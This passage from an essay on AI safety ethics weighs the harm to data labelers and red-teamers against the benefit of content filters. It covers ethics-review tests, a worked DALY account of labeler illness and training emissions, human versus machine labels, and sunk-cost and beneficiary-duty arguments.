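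*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the two leading tests. One, Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis, divides a study's procedures into those that might treat the participant and those that only gather data. A benefit from one procedure cannot justify the risk of another. For a possible treatment, experts must honestly disagree about which option is best, the procedure must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given its potential benefits to the participant. For a data-gathering procedure, the researchers must minimize the risk, and the knowledge gained must justify what remains. If the participants are vulnerable, that risk must be no more than slightly above minimal.

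David Wendler and Franklin Miller consider the line between treatment and data-gathering unclear. Their net risks test asks the same questions of every procedure:

1. Have the researchers minimized its risks?
2. Does it offer the participant enough potential medical benefit to compensate for the risks that remain? If so, it passes.
3. If not, is the net risk low enough, and does the procedure's value to society justify it?
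4. Are the net risks of all the procedures together still acceptable?

Suppose a university recruits 50 adults to red-team a chatbot for 20 one-hour sessions each. They try to make it produce violent and racist material, then rate what it writes. To minimize the risk, the researchers could let people choose their topics, exclude anyone in treatment for trauma, and use published attacks instead of having people reinvent them. All the remaining risk is net risk, because only medical benefits can offset it and neither task offers any. Wages do not count, so the test is stricter than the first step of PRAISE, the ethics argument by Porter and colleagues, where a wage is enough to show that labelers do not bear risk without benefit.

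It is harder to judge whether the net risk is low enough, because nobody has measured how often red-teaming makes people ill. If each session had a 0.2% chance of causing distress that lasts more than a month, a board might accept the risk of a single session. Over 20 independent sessions, however, each person's chance would be 1 − 0.998^20, or about 3.9%, and roughly two of the 50 people would suffer lasting distress. The fourth question matters most here, and it would matter even more for labelers, who may read 200 passages in a day, none of which seems dangerous on its own.

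The board could ask the team to limit each person to five sessions, which would lower the individual risk to 1%. But to do the same amount of testing, the team would need 200 people, and about two of them would still suffer lasting distress. A board that considers only the risk to each participant can therefore approve a change that prevents no harm. As with limits on labelers' daily reading, spreading the exposure lowers the total harm only if harm rises faster than hours of exposure, so a board should ask for the total too.

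A board using component analysis would treat this study in almost the same way, because all the procedures only gather data. The two tests would differ if the team offered participants free therapy for problems they already had. Under component analysis, that benefit could not offset the risk of red-teaming. In a later seven-step version of the net risks test, by Annette Rid and Wendler, the board does consider whether the benefits of one procedure can justify the net risks of another. Component analysis would also cap the risk if the board considered the participants vulnerable. A board could reasonably apply this cap to people who cannot afford to turn down the work, and no amount of social value could then override it.

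*Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) argues that Wendler and Miller's test meets none of five requirements, among them protecting subjects, allowing research to proceed and explaining how doctors may offer their patients a place in a trial. The last requirement matters a great deal in medicine but very little for safety cases, because a red-teamer is not the researcher's patient.

Bernabe and colleagues criticize both tests for failing to separate four tasks: gathering facts about risks and benefits, judging how much they matter, reducing the risks, and making the decision. They would leave the fact-gathering to the study's sponsor, who has the experts. For AI safety work, the developer would then supply the figures on its own labelers' health, so the board would need some way to check them.

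### Attempts to widen review

Most proposals to extend ethics review add either new people or new kinds of harm. *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2019), the most relevant to labelers, proposes advance review for any project that exposes some people to more than minimal risk for the possible benefit of others. The rule would apply whether or not the project counted as research, at least if a federal agency ran or supported it. Labeling descriptions of child abuse for a filter closely fits the risk criterion. But so does firefighting, so a workable rule would have to exempt jobs that already have good safety regulation. It would also have to extend beyond federal projects to cover most commercial labeling.

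The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research. Its 2013 version already called for research to minimize possible environmental harm, according to a comparison of the texts by DGHO, a German society of cancer and blood specialists. The 2024 revision applies to a study's design as well as its conduct, and adds that research should avoid harm where possible and strive for sustainability. Including the design is useful because a team that has already chosen a very large model and a coal-powered data center can do little to reduce the harm. But the clause sets no limit on harm and provides no method for weighing emissions against the value of the results. Because most AI safety work is not medical research, the clause could serve only as an example.

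Stanford University has extended review to the later use of research. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers applying to participating grant programs describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A faculty panel discusses the plan with them, and they must complete the process before they can receive the money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the first year, with a large AI grant program, in *Ethics and society review* (2021). All the researchers who responded were willing to use it again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. These opinions don't show whether the changes prevented any harm. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and misuse of the results. The review fills much of the gap left by the rule on long-range effects, but does less for the people who label the data.

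AI conferences ask more directly about labelers' working conditions. In its 2024 paper checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors to provide the instructions they gave crowdworkers and details of how much they paid them. Pay had to be at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. NeurIPS also asked whether participants had faced risks, whether authors had told them about those risks, and whether an ethics board had approved the work. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the conferences that Shmueli and colleagues surveyed, has used a similar checklist, with questions about consent and warnings to annotators. These questions should make it harder for authors to say nothing about labelers. But authors answer them when they submit a paper, after the labelers have done the work, and a developer that never publishes does not have to answer them. The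 minimum wage requirement also does not limit how much disturbing material a person reads.

### What review adds to a tally of harm

Review requires consent, which a count of lost health leaves out. Under the Common Rule, researchers generally have to tell subjects about foreseeable risks and obtain their consent. A filter project would therefore have to describe the material before anyone accepts the job, perhaps with a mild sample, instead of advertising for call center agents. Consent respects people's choices and can reduce the number of injuries by letting people with a history of trauma decline the work, though it does not make an injury less severe.

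Research subjects can also leave a study at any time without penalty. A labeler who leaves usually loses her income, which is a heavy penalty if she has no other work. To give her a comparable right, the employer would have to offer her ordinary labeling at the same pay, though this would not undo any harm from what she had already read.

The greatest advantage of ethics review may be its timing. A board sees the plan while the team can still change it, and can require a two-week pilot with health checks before the full project. It can also stop a study if serious harm appears. An assessor who adds up the harm after a filter is finished cannot prevent harm to the people who worked on it, though the assessment may improve the next project.

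Review also has drawbacks. Shmueli and colleagues note that it is hard to measure how well boards work, and that critics accuse them of burdening low-risk research with bureaucracy. A delay can also hurt people outside the study. If a filter would protect 1,000 users a week from serious abuse, an eight-week review leaves 8,000 unprotected, and the rule on weighing risks does not require a board to count them. A board could shorten the wait by approving a standard labeling plan in advance, with fixed limits on exposure, and letting any team that follows it start immediately.

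## A worked account for one AI safety measure

Suppose a developer hires 200 people to read and sort abusive text, trains a filter on their labels, and adds the filter to a chatbot with 10 million users. A rough account of the harm needs only a few inputs, but the developer would have to guess several of them because nobody has published good figures.

### Illness among the labelers

The harm to labelers, in DALYs, is the number of workers multiplied by the excess rate of illness, the disability weight and the duration in years.

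The figure of 200 workers is an assumption, and a high one. OpenAI's project in Nairobi used about 36 people. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which describes a dataset for training filters, reports an average of twelve annotators over six months, and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports a stable core of 20 to 30.

The excess rate is the percentage of workers who have an illness they would not have had without the job. The calculation uses 10 percentage points for both PTSD and depression, close to the 11-point gap that Gauthier and colleagues found between American moderators and their comparison group. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the PTSD gap runs from about −13 to 35 points, so the true excess could be zero or three times the assumed figure.

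The disability weight comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the health lost to each disease. The study counts PTSD as an anxiety disorder, according to the diagnostic codes listed in *Association of Unemployment and Government Stringency With the Increased Burden of Anxiety*. *The economic case for increased investment in the treatment of adolescents* (Sweeny, Reavley and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's weights as 0.030 for mild anxiety, 0.133 for moderate and 0.523 for severe. About 51% of cases are mild, 30% moderate and 19% severe, which makes the average weight 0.156. The same calculation for depression gives 0.254.

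If we also assume that each illness lasts two years, the result is 200 × 0.10 × 0.156 × 2 = 6.2 DALYs. Twenty people who would otherwise have been well would be ill for two years.

### Carbon and water

If training the filter takes 10,000 GPU hours, including failed attempts, it would emit about 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and consume 16,000 liters of water at the rates measured for Olmo 3. The carbon figure includes a share of the emissions from making the chips. Many filters need far less GPU time. *Fence* (2026), for example, trained small filters on a Tesla T4, an older and much less powerful GPU.

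The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2018) publishes factors for converting emissions into lost health. These factors come from a later version of the method used in the catalytic converter study, with the same three perspectives.

| Perspective | Years ahead | DALYs per tonne of carbon dioxide | Harm from training the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 20 | 0.000081 | 3 hours |
| Hierarchist | 100 | 0.00093 | 1.5 days |
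| Egalitarian | 1,000 | 0.013 | 3 weeks |

The water adds about 20 minutes under the default, hierarchist perspective. Labelers' illness, at 6.2 years, is more than 1,500 times the harm from carbon under that perspective and about 110 times under the egalitarian one. For the carbon to match the illness, training the filter would have to emit 6,700 tonnes under the hierarchist perspective, or about 480 tonnes under the egalitarian one. Developing the whole Olmo 3 family of language models emitted 4,251 tonnes.

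In the earlier example of a service that answers a billion prompts a day, running a filter that adds 23.7% to the computing uses 21 million kWh a year. On the Texas grid, the emissions would cause about 6.6 DALYs, so running the filter would do as much harm every year as its labeling did once. A filter that adds 1% would cause about 0.3 DALYs a year. A net test has to subtract the harm from running the filter from the benefit, even though it is not process harm.

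### How much of the harm belongs to safety

This labeling also has commercial value. Perrigo reported that GPT-3 was hard to sell because it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, and that the Nairobi labels also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from its training data. A developer could therefore argue that only part of the 6.2 DALYs should be attributed to safety.

The simplest rule is to attribute all the harm to safety. Another is to divide the harm in proportion to the volume of work. If 60% of the passages were for the filter and the other 40% were ordinary text for making the chatbot's answers more helpful, safety's share would be 3.7 DALYs.

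But some passages do more harm than others. At the rates in OpenAI's moderation project (40% harmful among selected passages, 3.4% among random ones), the filter's passages would contain 95% of the harmful text, and the safety work's share of the harm would be 5.9 DALYs. Dividing the harm by volume understates the safety work's share because it attributes some of that harm to hours of harmless reading.

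A consequential assessor would count only the harm that would not have happened without the safety purpose. A developer that cared only about sales might buy many labels for descriptions of abuse to avoid embarrassing its customers. If such a developer would have commissioned three quarters of the work, the safety purpose added 1.6 DALYs.

| Rule | Safety's share | Harm in DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| All to safety | 100% | 6.2 |
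| By number of passages | 60% | 3.7 |
| By number of harmful passages | 95% | 5.9 |
| Only what the safety purpose added | 25% | 1.6 |

The harm figure varies by a factor of four depending on the rule, so a developer that wanted a low figure could choose the rule that gives one. But the last rule applies to the benefit too. A filter built only to protect sales would also have prevented some harm to users. If it would have prevented 90% as much as the actual filter, only the remaining 10% counts as a benefit of the safety purpose. The actual filter would then have to prevent 15.6 DALYs in total for the added benefit to cover the added harm of 1.6. Under the first rule, it would have to prevent only 6.2.

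None of these rules changes how many labelers fall ill. Any harm not attributed to safety belongs in an assessment of the product, and if nobody does that assessment, the harm is left out of the accounts.

### How much harm the filter must prevent

The break-even point can be expressed as the number of depressive episodes prevented among users. According to Sweeny and colleagues, the Global Burden of Disease study assumes that an average depressive episode lasts 0.65 years. At the average weight of 0.254, one episode equals 0.165 DALYs, so if all the labeling harm is attributed to the filter, it breaks even by preventing 38 episodes. With 10 million users, that is one episode for every 265,000 people, or 20 seconds of healthy life per user.

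Some of the inputs are weak, so the next table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Range tested | Harm in DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 200 | 12 to 200 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Excess illness | 10 points | 0 to 35 points | 0 to 22 |
| Disability weight | 0.156 | 0.030 to 0.625 | 1.2 to 25 |
| Duration | 2 years | 0.65 to 18 years | 2.0 to 56 |
| Carbon perspective | Hierarchist | Individualist to egalitarian | 6.2 to 6.3 |

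Duration matters most, and two years is probably too short for PTSD. *Post-traumatic stress disorder in Australia* (Kroeger, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey to project that 24% of people with PTSD recover within two years, 33% within five and 53% within 30. Linear interpolation between these estimates gives an average of about 18 years of illness in the first 30. *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* puts the average duration of symptoms at six years, ranging from about one year after natural disasters to more than 13 after combat. These surveys cover people who were assaulted or lived through wars, and reading about violence generally does less lasting damage, so 18 years is best treated as an upper limit.

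The highest disability weight comes from a Korean study of depression, *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach*, which uses 0.551, 0.756 and 0.838 for mild, moderate and severe episodes. These average 0.625 if the mix of cases is the same. A higher weight would also increase the benefit of preventing depression with the filter, so the choice of weight affects the break-even point less than the table suggests.

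The number of workers is a poor measure of exposure. The 32 annotators who worked on *SEA-Guard* (2026), a filter for Southeast Asian languages, each reviewed only 100 samples per language and could opt out. Employees in Nairobi said they read more than 100 passages a day, but even their total exposure may have been fairly short. OpenAI told Perrigo the contracts were worth about $150,000, and the hourly rate was $12.50, so it paid for about 12,000 hours, or 37 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 workers. Gauthier and colleagues studied only moderators who had done the job for at least three months, so an excess of 10 points may be too high for a brief project.

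Using the highest value for every input gives about 790 DALYs. That combination is implausible, partly because it pairs a weight for depression with a duration for PTSD. Even then, the filter would offset this harm if it saved each of its 10 million users 41 minutes of healthy life, or prevented one depressive episode for every 2,100 users.

Counting process harm is therefore unlikely to change the conclusion about a filter that works reasonably well and has millions of users, but it could for a filter with few users. With 10,000 users and the original inputs, the filter would have to save each user five and a half hours, or prevent one episode for every 265 people, to offset the process harm. A developer with so few users should probably reuse existing labels instead of commissioning its own. Process harm could also outweigh the benefit of a small improvement to a filter that already works,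 because the extra protection alone has to justify the new labels.

### Human labels or machine labels

The account is more useful for choosing how to build the filter. Suppose a language model could write and label most of the examples, with 20 people checking them instead of 200 doing all the labeling. If each checker had the same exposure as before, illness among them would come to 0.62 DALYs. If the model's work took another 10,000 GPU hours, that would add 0.004 DALYs. The total would be 0.63 DALYs, 5.6 fewer than with 200 labelers.

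That allowance for computing is generous. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier scored 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU hours. At Olmo 3's rates, the emissions would cause the loss of two hours of healthy life. The scores were rough, though: in an audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severely harmful, 61% were harmless and only 2.7% were confirmed as severe. The researchers had set a low threshold to miss less of the harmful text, which suited their purpose but would make the classifier a poor filter.

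Machine labels can work much better than that. *Large Language models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers that were trained on labels from several language models and performed as well as classifiers trained on human labels. If the machine-labeled filter protects users as well as the human-labeled one, it is clearly better on this account.

Other results are less encouraging. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic text politely, using toxic examples written either by people or by language models. Models trained on the machine-written examples scored up to 30% lower, because language models kept using the same few insults. The study tested rewriting rather than filtering, and having a model write examples is more likely to narrow their range than having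 it label text that people wrote. But a filter trained on a narrow range of abuse could plausibly miss other kinds.

If the human-labeled filter prevents V DALYs and the machine-labeled filter prevents a fraction r fewer, the net advantage of machine labels is 5.6 − rV DALYs.

| Harm prevented with human labels | Equal protection | 5% less protection | 30% less protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 DALYs | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
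| 100 DALYs | 5.6 | 0.6 | −24 |
| 1,000 DALYs | 5.6 | −44 | −294 |

For a filter that prevents 1,000 DALYs, losing 0.6% of the protection would cancel the saving. A developer would struggle to detect a loss that small. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people each checked 128 machine-labeled items and between them disagreed with only one label. That is a good result for little reading, but if 1% of labels were wrong, more than a quarter of random samples of 128 would contain no errors.

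A net test therefore tends to favor human labels for the most widely used filters unless machine labels are almost exactly as good. But a developer can use both. For *Granite Guardian* (2024), people labeled examples that were hardest for an earlier version of the filter to classify. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) combined human labels, public datasets and machine-written examples, using the last partly for material that would be unsafe for annotators to produce. If 50 people labeling only difficult cases gave the same protection as 200 labeling everything, their illness would come to 1.6 DALYs, three quarters less than for the larger group. The reduction would be smaller if the difficult cases were also the most disturbing.

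Machine labeling may also depend on people the account leaves out. *GLiGuard* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to sort unsafe text into categories, but took its basic safe and unsafe labels from an existing human-annotated dataset. A consequential assessor would count no harm to those annotators, because they had already done the reading, unless demand for such datasets led someone to commission more. An attributional assessor would assign the new filter a share of the harm to the annotators.

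Replacing labelers also takes away their jobs, a loss that DALYs do not measure directly. When Sama ended its work for OpenAI, most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70, and others were dismissed. One labeler said staff had told managers that they supported their families with this work. Giving labelers ordinary labeling work at the same pay, as suggested above for those who want to stop, would keep most of the health benefit without making them poorer.

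### Data that could change the result

The largest gap is on the benefit side, where there seems to be no published estimate of how much illness a chatbot filter prevents, so V could be 10 or 10,000. Filters also do some harm by blocking things they should allow. Singh and colleagues report that their filter wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless images and documents, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm could turn away someone who needs help. A developer that introduced a filter in stages could compare users who had it with users who did not yet have it.

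However, the account leaves out deaths, which could make its estimate too low. In the Australian survey, 17.7% of people who had ever had PTSD had attempted suicide, compared with 3.9% of everyone else. Kroeger and colleagues do not show that PTSD caused the difference, and no study has measured suicide among labelers. But if a labeler who would have lived to 70 died at 28, the loss would be 42 DALYs, nearly seven times the original estimate for all 200 workers. One such death in every seven projects would roughly double the average harm.

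Estimating illness better would require a larger study than any so far. To detect a rise from 15% to 25% with 80% power, researchers would need about 250 labelers and 250 similar workers who do not read disturbing material. They would have to interview both groups before the work starts, when it ends, and a few years later, because how long illness lasts affects the result more than any other input tested here.

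## Whether harm already done should affect the decision to deploy

A developer usually finishes its safety case after the labelers have finished reading. Someone who accepts that the work made people ill may still think it is too late for that to affect whether the filter is deployed. Economists similarly advise ignoring "sunk" costs, which nobody can recover, when deciding what to do next.

1. By the time anyone judges the safety case, the labelers have already read the disturbing material.
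2. Refusing to deploy the filter would not undo any of their illness.
3. A harm should influence a decision only if the decision can change it.
4. The harm to the labelers should therefore not influence the decision to deploy.

The first premise is only partly true of most filters, the second is hard to dispute, and the third is a moral claim that many philosophers reject.

### Harm that still lies ahead

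Filters go out of date as people invent new insults and developers retrain the models that the filters protect. Labeling may therefore need to be repeated, and OpenAI's moderation team did label text in repeated rounds. Suppose producing the first set of labels caused 6.2 DALYs of harm, as in the worked account, and each yearly update causes another 2. Only the 6.2 can no longer be avoided. The updates are clearly worth making if each prevents a further 50 DALYs among users, but not if each prevents only 1.5. A developer that will need updates to keep the filter useful should count them before it deploys.

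Labelers' illness also continues after they stop reading. In the worked account, 20 labelers are each ill for two years. If the developer decides about deployment six months after they fall ill, three quarters of the harm, about 4.7 DALYs, is still to come. Treatment might reduce that remaining harm, but withholding the filter would not. The sunk-cost argument can therefore be correct about deployment while the developer still has a good deal to do for the labelers.

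Past harm is also evidence about future harm. McMahan (2015) makes this point about war in *Proportionality and Time*. A government whose casualty forecasts keep turning out too low is more likely to be biased or incompetent than unlucky, so its next forecast deserves less trust. Likewise, a developer that predicted no illness and then had 20 sick labelers deserves less trust when it describes the risks of the next round.

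### Whether past harm uses up a budget

Philosophers have debated the third premise mainly in the ethics of war. Suppose a just cause would justify at most 1,000 civilian deaths. An army has already caused 1,000 without achieving it, but could now succeed with 500 more. On the Quota View, the army must stop because the total would exceed 1,000. On the Prospective View, which McMahan defends, only the 500 deaths still to come count against continuing.

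McMahan imagines that the first state withdraws and a second state, which has killed nobody, achieves the same aim in a war that causes 500 deaths. The second state's war seems permissible, so it would be strange to forbid the first state to achieve the same aim with the same number of further deaths.

Critics reply that an army could go on like this forever, each time promising that the next 500 deaths will be the last. McMahan thinks a long run of honest mistakes is very unlikely, but he accepts that his view would allow the army to continue even after such a run. Suppose a government would spend up to $1 million to save a life and can buy a 99.99% chance of saving one for a penny. If it fails 10 billion times through incredibly bad luck, it will have spent $100 million, but the next penny will still be worth spending.

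*Moral Sunk Costs* looks for a middle position using a variation on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever. Pulling it may stop the trolley harmlessly, or may send it round a loop where it kills one person and heads for the five again, with a new person now on the loop. The Quota View would forbid a further pull even if it risked only somebody's finger, while the Prospective View would allow any number of deaths, one after another.

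The paper's alternative, the Discount View, holds that the reasons for rescuing the five weaken with each failed attempt but never fall below a certain level. Their lives are worth as much as before, but their claim to another chance is weaker because they have already had a fair chance of survival at other people's expense.

Suppose a developer thinks a filter is worth up to 10 DALYs of illness among labelers. Producing the first set of labels causes all 10, but bad instructions make the labels useless, and a second set would cause 4 more. The developer should give up under the Quota View and go ahead under the Prospective View. Under the Discount View, it may go ahead if its weakened reasons for doing so still outweigh the 4 DALYs of further harm.

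The views almost agree about a finished filter. The Quota View forbids further harm, but deploying the filter requires no more reading. Only its electricity use would count against it, and refusing a useful filter on that ground would be much like refusing to risk the finger. The Discount View weakens only the claims of people for whose sake others have already suffered. *Moral Sunk Costs* points out that the people who benefit from a long-term policy often change over time. The users of a chatbot also change.

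The Discount View is more useful for deciding who should do the next round of labeling. In another version of the trolley case, the trolley causes severe but temporary pain instead of death, and the same person is on the loop every time. After pulling the lever enough times, the bystander has to stop and let the five suffer the pain. A developer could reasonably decide on similar grounds not to give every new batch of abuse to the labelers who read the last one.

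Past harm could also count in favor of deployment. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly's suggestion that people may reasonably want others' sacrifices not to be in vain. McMahan finds this plausible for soldiers who knowingly risked their lives for a cause. It is less plausible for a labeler who thought she was applying to a call center. She may be glad that the filter protects people, but the developer has no standing to cite her suffering as a reason to release its product.

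### Judging a rule instead of a single decision

A developer can exploit the sunk-cost argument by commissioning labels as cheaply as possible, presenting the regulator with a finished filter, and pointing out that rejecting it would help nobody. *The War Trap* (2015) describes a similar dilemma, in which someone may be permitted to contribute to a project that is unjust as a whole because the contribution is justified looking forward.

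The law sometimes deals with this by setting a rule that applies whatever the merits of the individual case. *Wrongful Benefit & Arctic Drilling* (Cornell and Light, 2017) discusses the American rule that prosecutors may not use documents that government agents found in an unconstitutional search. Excluding a document does not undo the search, and it may let a guilty person go free. American courts accept this mainly because the rule discourages future illegal searches.

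A regulator could similarly announce that nobody may deploy a filter unless its labelers stayed within a limit on exposure. Suppose that precautions would prevent 13 of the 20 illnesses in the worked account, saving about 4.1 DALYs, and that the filter prevents 100 DALYs among users. If the regulator judges each finished filter on its own, every filter passes and developers have no regulatory reason to pay for the precautions. Developers might respond to the exposure limit in three ways.

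| Response to the rule | Effect on labelers | Effect on users | Net change in DALYs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precautions | 13 fewer illnesses | None | 4.1 |
| Abandon the filter | 20 fewer illnesses | Lose all the protection | −93.8 |
| Buy labels from a supplier that hides its working conditions | None, or worse | None | 0 or less |

Abandoning one filter would cancel the gain from about 23 developers taking precautions. If a filter prevents only 10 DALYs, abandoning it loses 3.8 DALYs, slightly less than one developer saves by taking precautions. A ban on deployment is therefore easiest to defend for filters that do little good.

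The threat to block deployment may not be credible either. When a developer breaks the rule and presents a finished filter, the regulator can enforce the rule only by giving up 100 DALYs of protection, and developers can predict that it will be tempted to make an exception. A regulator that inspects the work after the first few hundred passages would lose much less by stopping it.

Making the developer pay for each illness would keep the filter in use. If the precautions cost $100,000 and prevent 13 illnesses, a developer that cares only about money will take them once each illness costs it more than about $7,700. But the developer would then have a reason to dispute every diagnosis, and the clinical evidence is too weak to settle most disputes about cause. Charging for each hour of exposure above the limit would avoid those disputes, provided someone verified the hours.

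Evidence from other supply chains suggests that withdrawal is a real danger. A 2010 US law required listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, and whether they might have financed armed groups. The law did not ban the minerals, but some buyers avoided the region altogether, and miners with no connection to armed groups lost customers. Cornell and Light favor certification, modeled on the scheme for conflict diamonds, as one way to control oil drilling in newly melted parts of the Arctic. Certifying labeling offices could let developers keep buying from those that treat people well, though the certificate's reliability would depend on the quality of inspections.

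No study seems to have examined how AI developers change their labeling when a rule makes them responsible for it. Meta replaced one Nairobi contractor with another, which shows that the work is easy to move, but not that regulation would cause companies to move it. The EU's supply-chain directive might eventually provide better evidence, but companies do not have to comply until 2029.

### Data from unethical experiments

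Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to use results from Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners. In one project, experimenters studied the treatment of hypothermia by putting prisoners in tanks of icy water, and many of the prisoners died. Nothing in data labeling is comparable to this crime, but the debate is useful because it concerns whether someone may benefit from information after the harm that produced it has ended.

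Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, set out the cases for and against using Nazi data. The main argument for using it is the sunk-cost argument that nobody can undo the harm, while discarding a useful result could lead to more deaths. Farahani and Janhonen doubt that much of the data is scientifically sound, but assume for the sake of argument that some of it is. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* goes further, arguing that benefiting from unethical past research is ethically required when the benefits are large enough.

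Opponents have several replies. *The echo of Nuremberg* (1991) argues against using the data on the basis of the victims' rights, and notes that its publication has offended many survivors. Farahani and Janhonen discuss complicity, which comes in degrees. A patient who receives a treatment is less complicit than a researcher who deliberately chooses the dataset. They also consider whether routine use of such data may lead future scientists to believe that a good enough result will excuse the method.

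This last argument is stronger for labels than for Nazi data, though the wrong done to labelers is far smaller. The Nazi regime is gone, and citing its doctors' research doesn't pay them. But a contractor that mistreats labelers may still be in business, and a developer that keeps buying its labels pays for more mistreatment.

But refusing to use tainted labels can cause new harm. A developer that throws away 100,000 labeled descriptions of violence may have to pay other people to read similar material. Even with the precautions in the example above, seven of 200 new labelers would become ill. Farahani and Janhonen's researchers don't face this choice, because nobody would repeat the original experiments.

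Farahani and Janhonen also reject the argument that using the data gives meaning to the victims' lives, because it treats people's worth as depending on their usefulness as research subjects. They describe an alternative from the philosopher Quinn, who connects dignity with control over one's own life. On this view, the victims or their families should decide what happens to the data. A developer could ask its former labelers whether they want it to keep using their work, and on what terms. The labelers may well say yes and ask for treatment.

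Farahani and Janhonen would allow use for serious medical purposes if a board that includes representatives of the victims approves it and the expected gain in health meets a set minimum. A widely used filter might easily meet that minimum, so the representatives would probably provide most of the protection.

### What the beneficiaries owe

Cornell and Light propose that it is wrong to benefit knowingly from a bad act if the benefit is closely enough connected to it. A narrow version of this principle applies only to wrongdoers, such as a murderer who tries to inherit from his victim. A wider version also applies to innocent people, because the object itself is tainted, as conflict diamonds arguably are. Under the narrow version, a university could freely use a public dataset with labels from an abusive office it had never dealt with, but under the wider version it might have to refuse them.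 Cornell and Light add that strong reasons for accepting the benefit can outweigh the wrong.

Another answer is that people who benefit from a wrong may keep the benefit but must compensate the victim. Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, defends this using an example from a critic, Robert Fullinwider. My neighbor pays for a new driveway, but an enemy of his switches the instructions and the workers pave mine. Fullinwider thinks I owe my neighbor nothing, because I did not choose the benefit. Butt agrees that charging me the full £500 would be unfair if I would never have paid that much. But if the new driveway is worth £200 to me, I can pay him £200 and be no worse off than before. Butt argues that if I condemn the wrong but refuse to pay for what I gained from it, my refusal "undermines the condemnation" because I am not taking my own judgment seriously.

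Butt's limit applies to people who benefit innocently, and the wrongdoer should normally pay first. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* describes a case by Avia Pasternak that is closer to labeling. A company knowingly contracts with an overseas factory whose bosses violate workers' rights. If the factory cannot pay full compensation, Pasternak argues, the company may owe the workers more than it gained.

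Suppose a contractor wrongly fails to provide counseling, saving the developer $50,000, and treating the sick labelers would cost $100,000. The developer gained only the $50,000 from this wrong, not the filter's whole value, because it could have had the same filter with counseling provided. If the contractor deceived the developer and cannot pay, Butt's limit on what the developer owes is $50,000. If the developer knew, it could owe the full $100,000 under Pasternak's argument. Spread over 10 million users, the full amount is one cent per user.

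Unterreiner thinks Pasternak's principle applies to too many people. It would be odd to fine an anti-smoking campaigner for choosing a job that exists because tobacco kills. Unterreiner would instead ask whether someone mainly aims to use the injustice for personal gain. *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* similarly argues that people who intend to benefit in certain ways are not innocent, even if they could not have avoided the benefit. A developer that chose a contractor because it skipped counseling would be open to criticism under all these theories.

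Some philosophers reject the idea that benefiting creates a duty to pay. *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (Huseby, 2015) calls it implausible in general, and *On corrective and distributive requirements* (Fornaroli, 2025) argues that it can be defended only as a matter of fair distribution, not of correcting a wrong. This criticism matters most for users and for developers that reuse old datasets. A company that chose the passages and set the deadlines helped cause the harm, so its duty to the labelers doesn't depend on whether it benefited.

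### What a safety case could include

A duty not to use the labels would fit badly into a safety case. If the developer removed the filter because of how it was made, the chatbot would become more dangerous, and the developer would have to report that in the safety case. The duty belongs in the rules for buying data, because at that stage a developer can still refuse a supplier without taking protection away from anyone.

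Acknowledgment would be much easier to include. The safety case could state, where it presents the filter as evidence, who labeled the data, how much disturbing text they read in a day, what limits applied and how many people became ill. Gillam, writing about Nazi data on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, argues that using the data may be possible if society has met its obligations to the victims, but only with complete openness about the source. For decades, medical papers cited the hypothermia results without indicating their source. A developer facing a lawsuit will not want to volunteer this information, so a regulator would probably have to require it from every developer. Disclosure would also show regulators which contractors keep harming people, but it would not provide therapy for the labelers who need it.

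The safety case could also depend on a claim that the developer has offered treatment and compensation to every labeler the work made ill, and an independent clinic or labor inspector could check the evidence. The developer can still meet this condition, whereas it cannot undo a two-year-old breach of an exposure limit. If it has not yet made the offer, users wait for the filter only until it does.

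## Whether protecting many people can offset harm to a few

Treatment and compensation help labelers who are already ill, but they don't settle whether a developer may start a project to make millions of users safer when it expects the work to make some of its labelers ill.

In the worked account, labeling made 20 of 200 people ill, causing 6.2 DALYs. If the filter prevents 100 DALYs among its 10 million users, the project easily passes a net test. Critics can accept these figures and still object that the harm and the benefit fall on different people.

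### The case for adding up everyone's harm

The best defense of the net test is that harm matters equally whoever bears it. A month of depression is as bad for a labeler in Nairobi as for a chatbot user in Ohio. An assessor who leaves out labelers gives their illness no weight, and may approve a filter that prevents 5 DALYs among users while causing 6.2 among labelers.

Impartiality also protects users. If the 100 DALYs consist entirely of depression, blocking the filter to spare 20 labelers would allow about 600 depressive episodes among users. Those episodes would be just as real even though nobody can name the users in advance.

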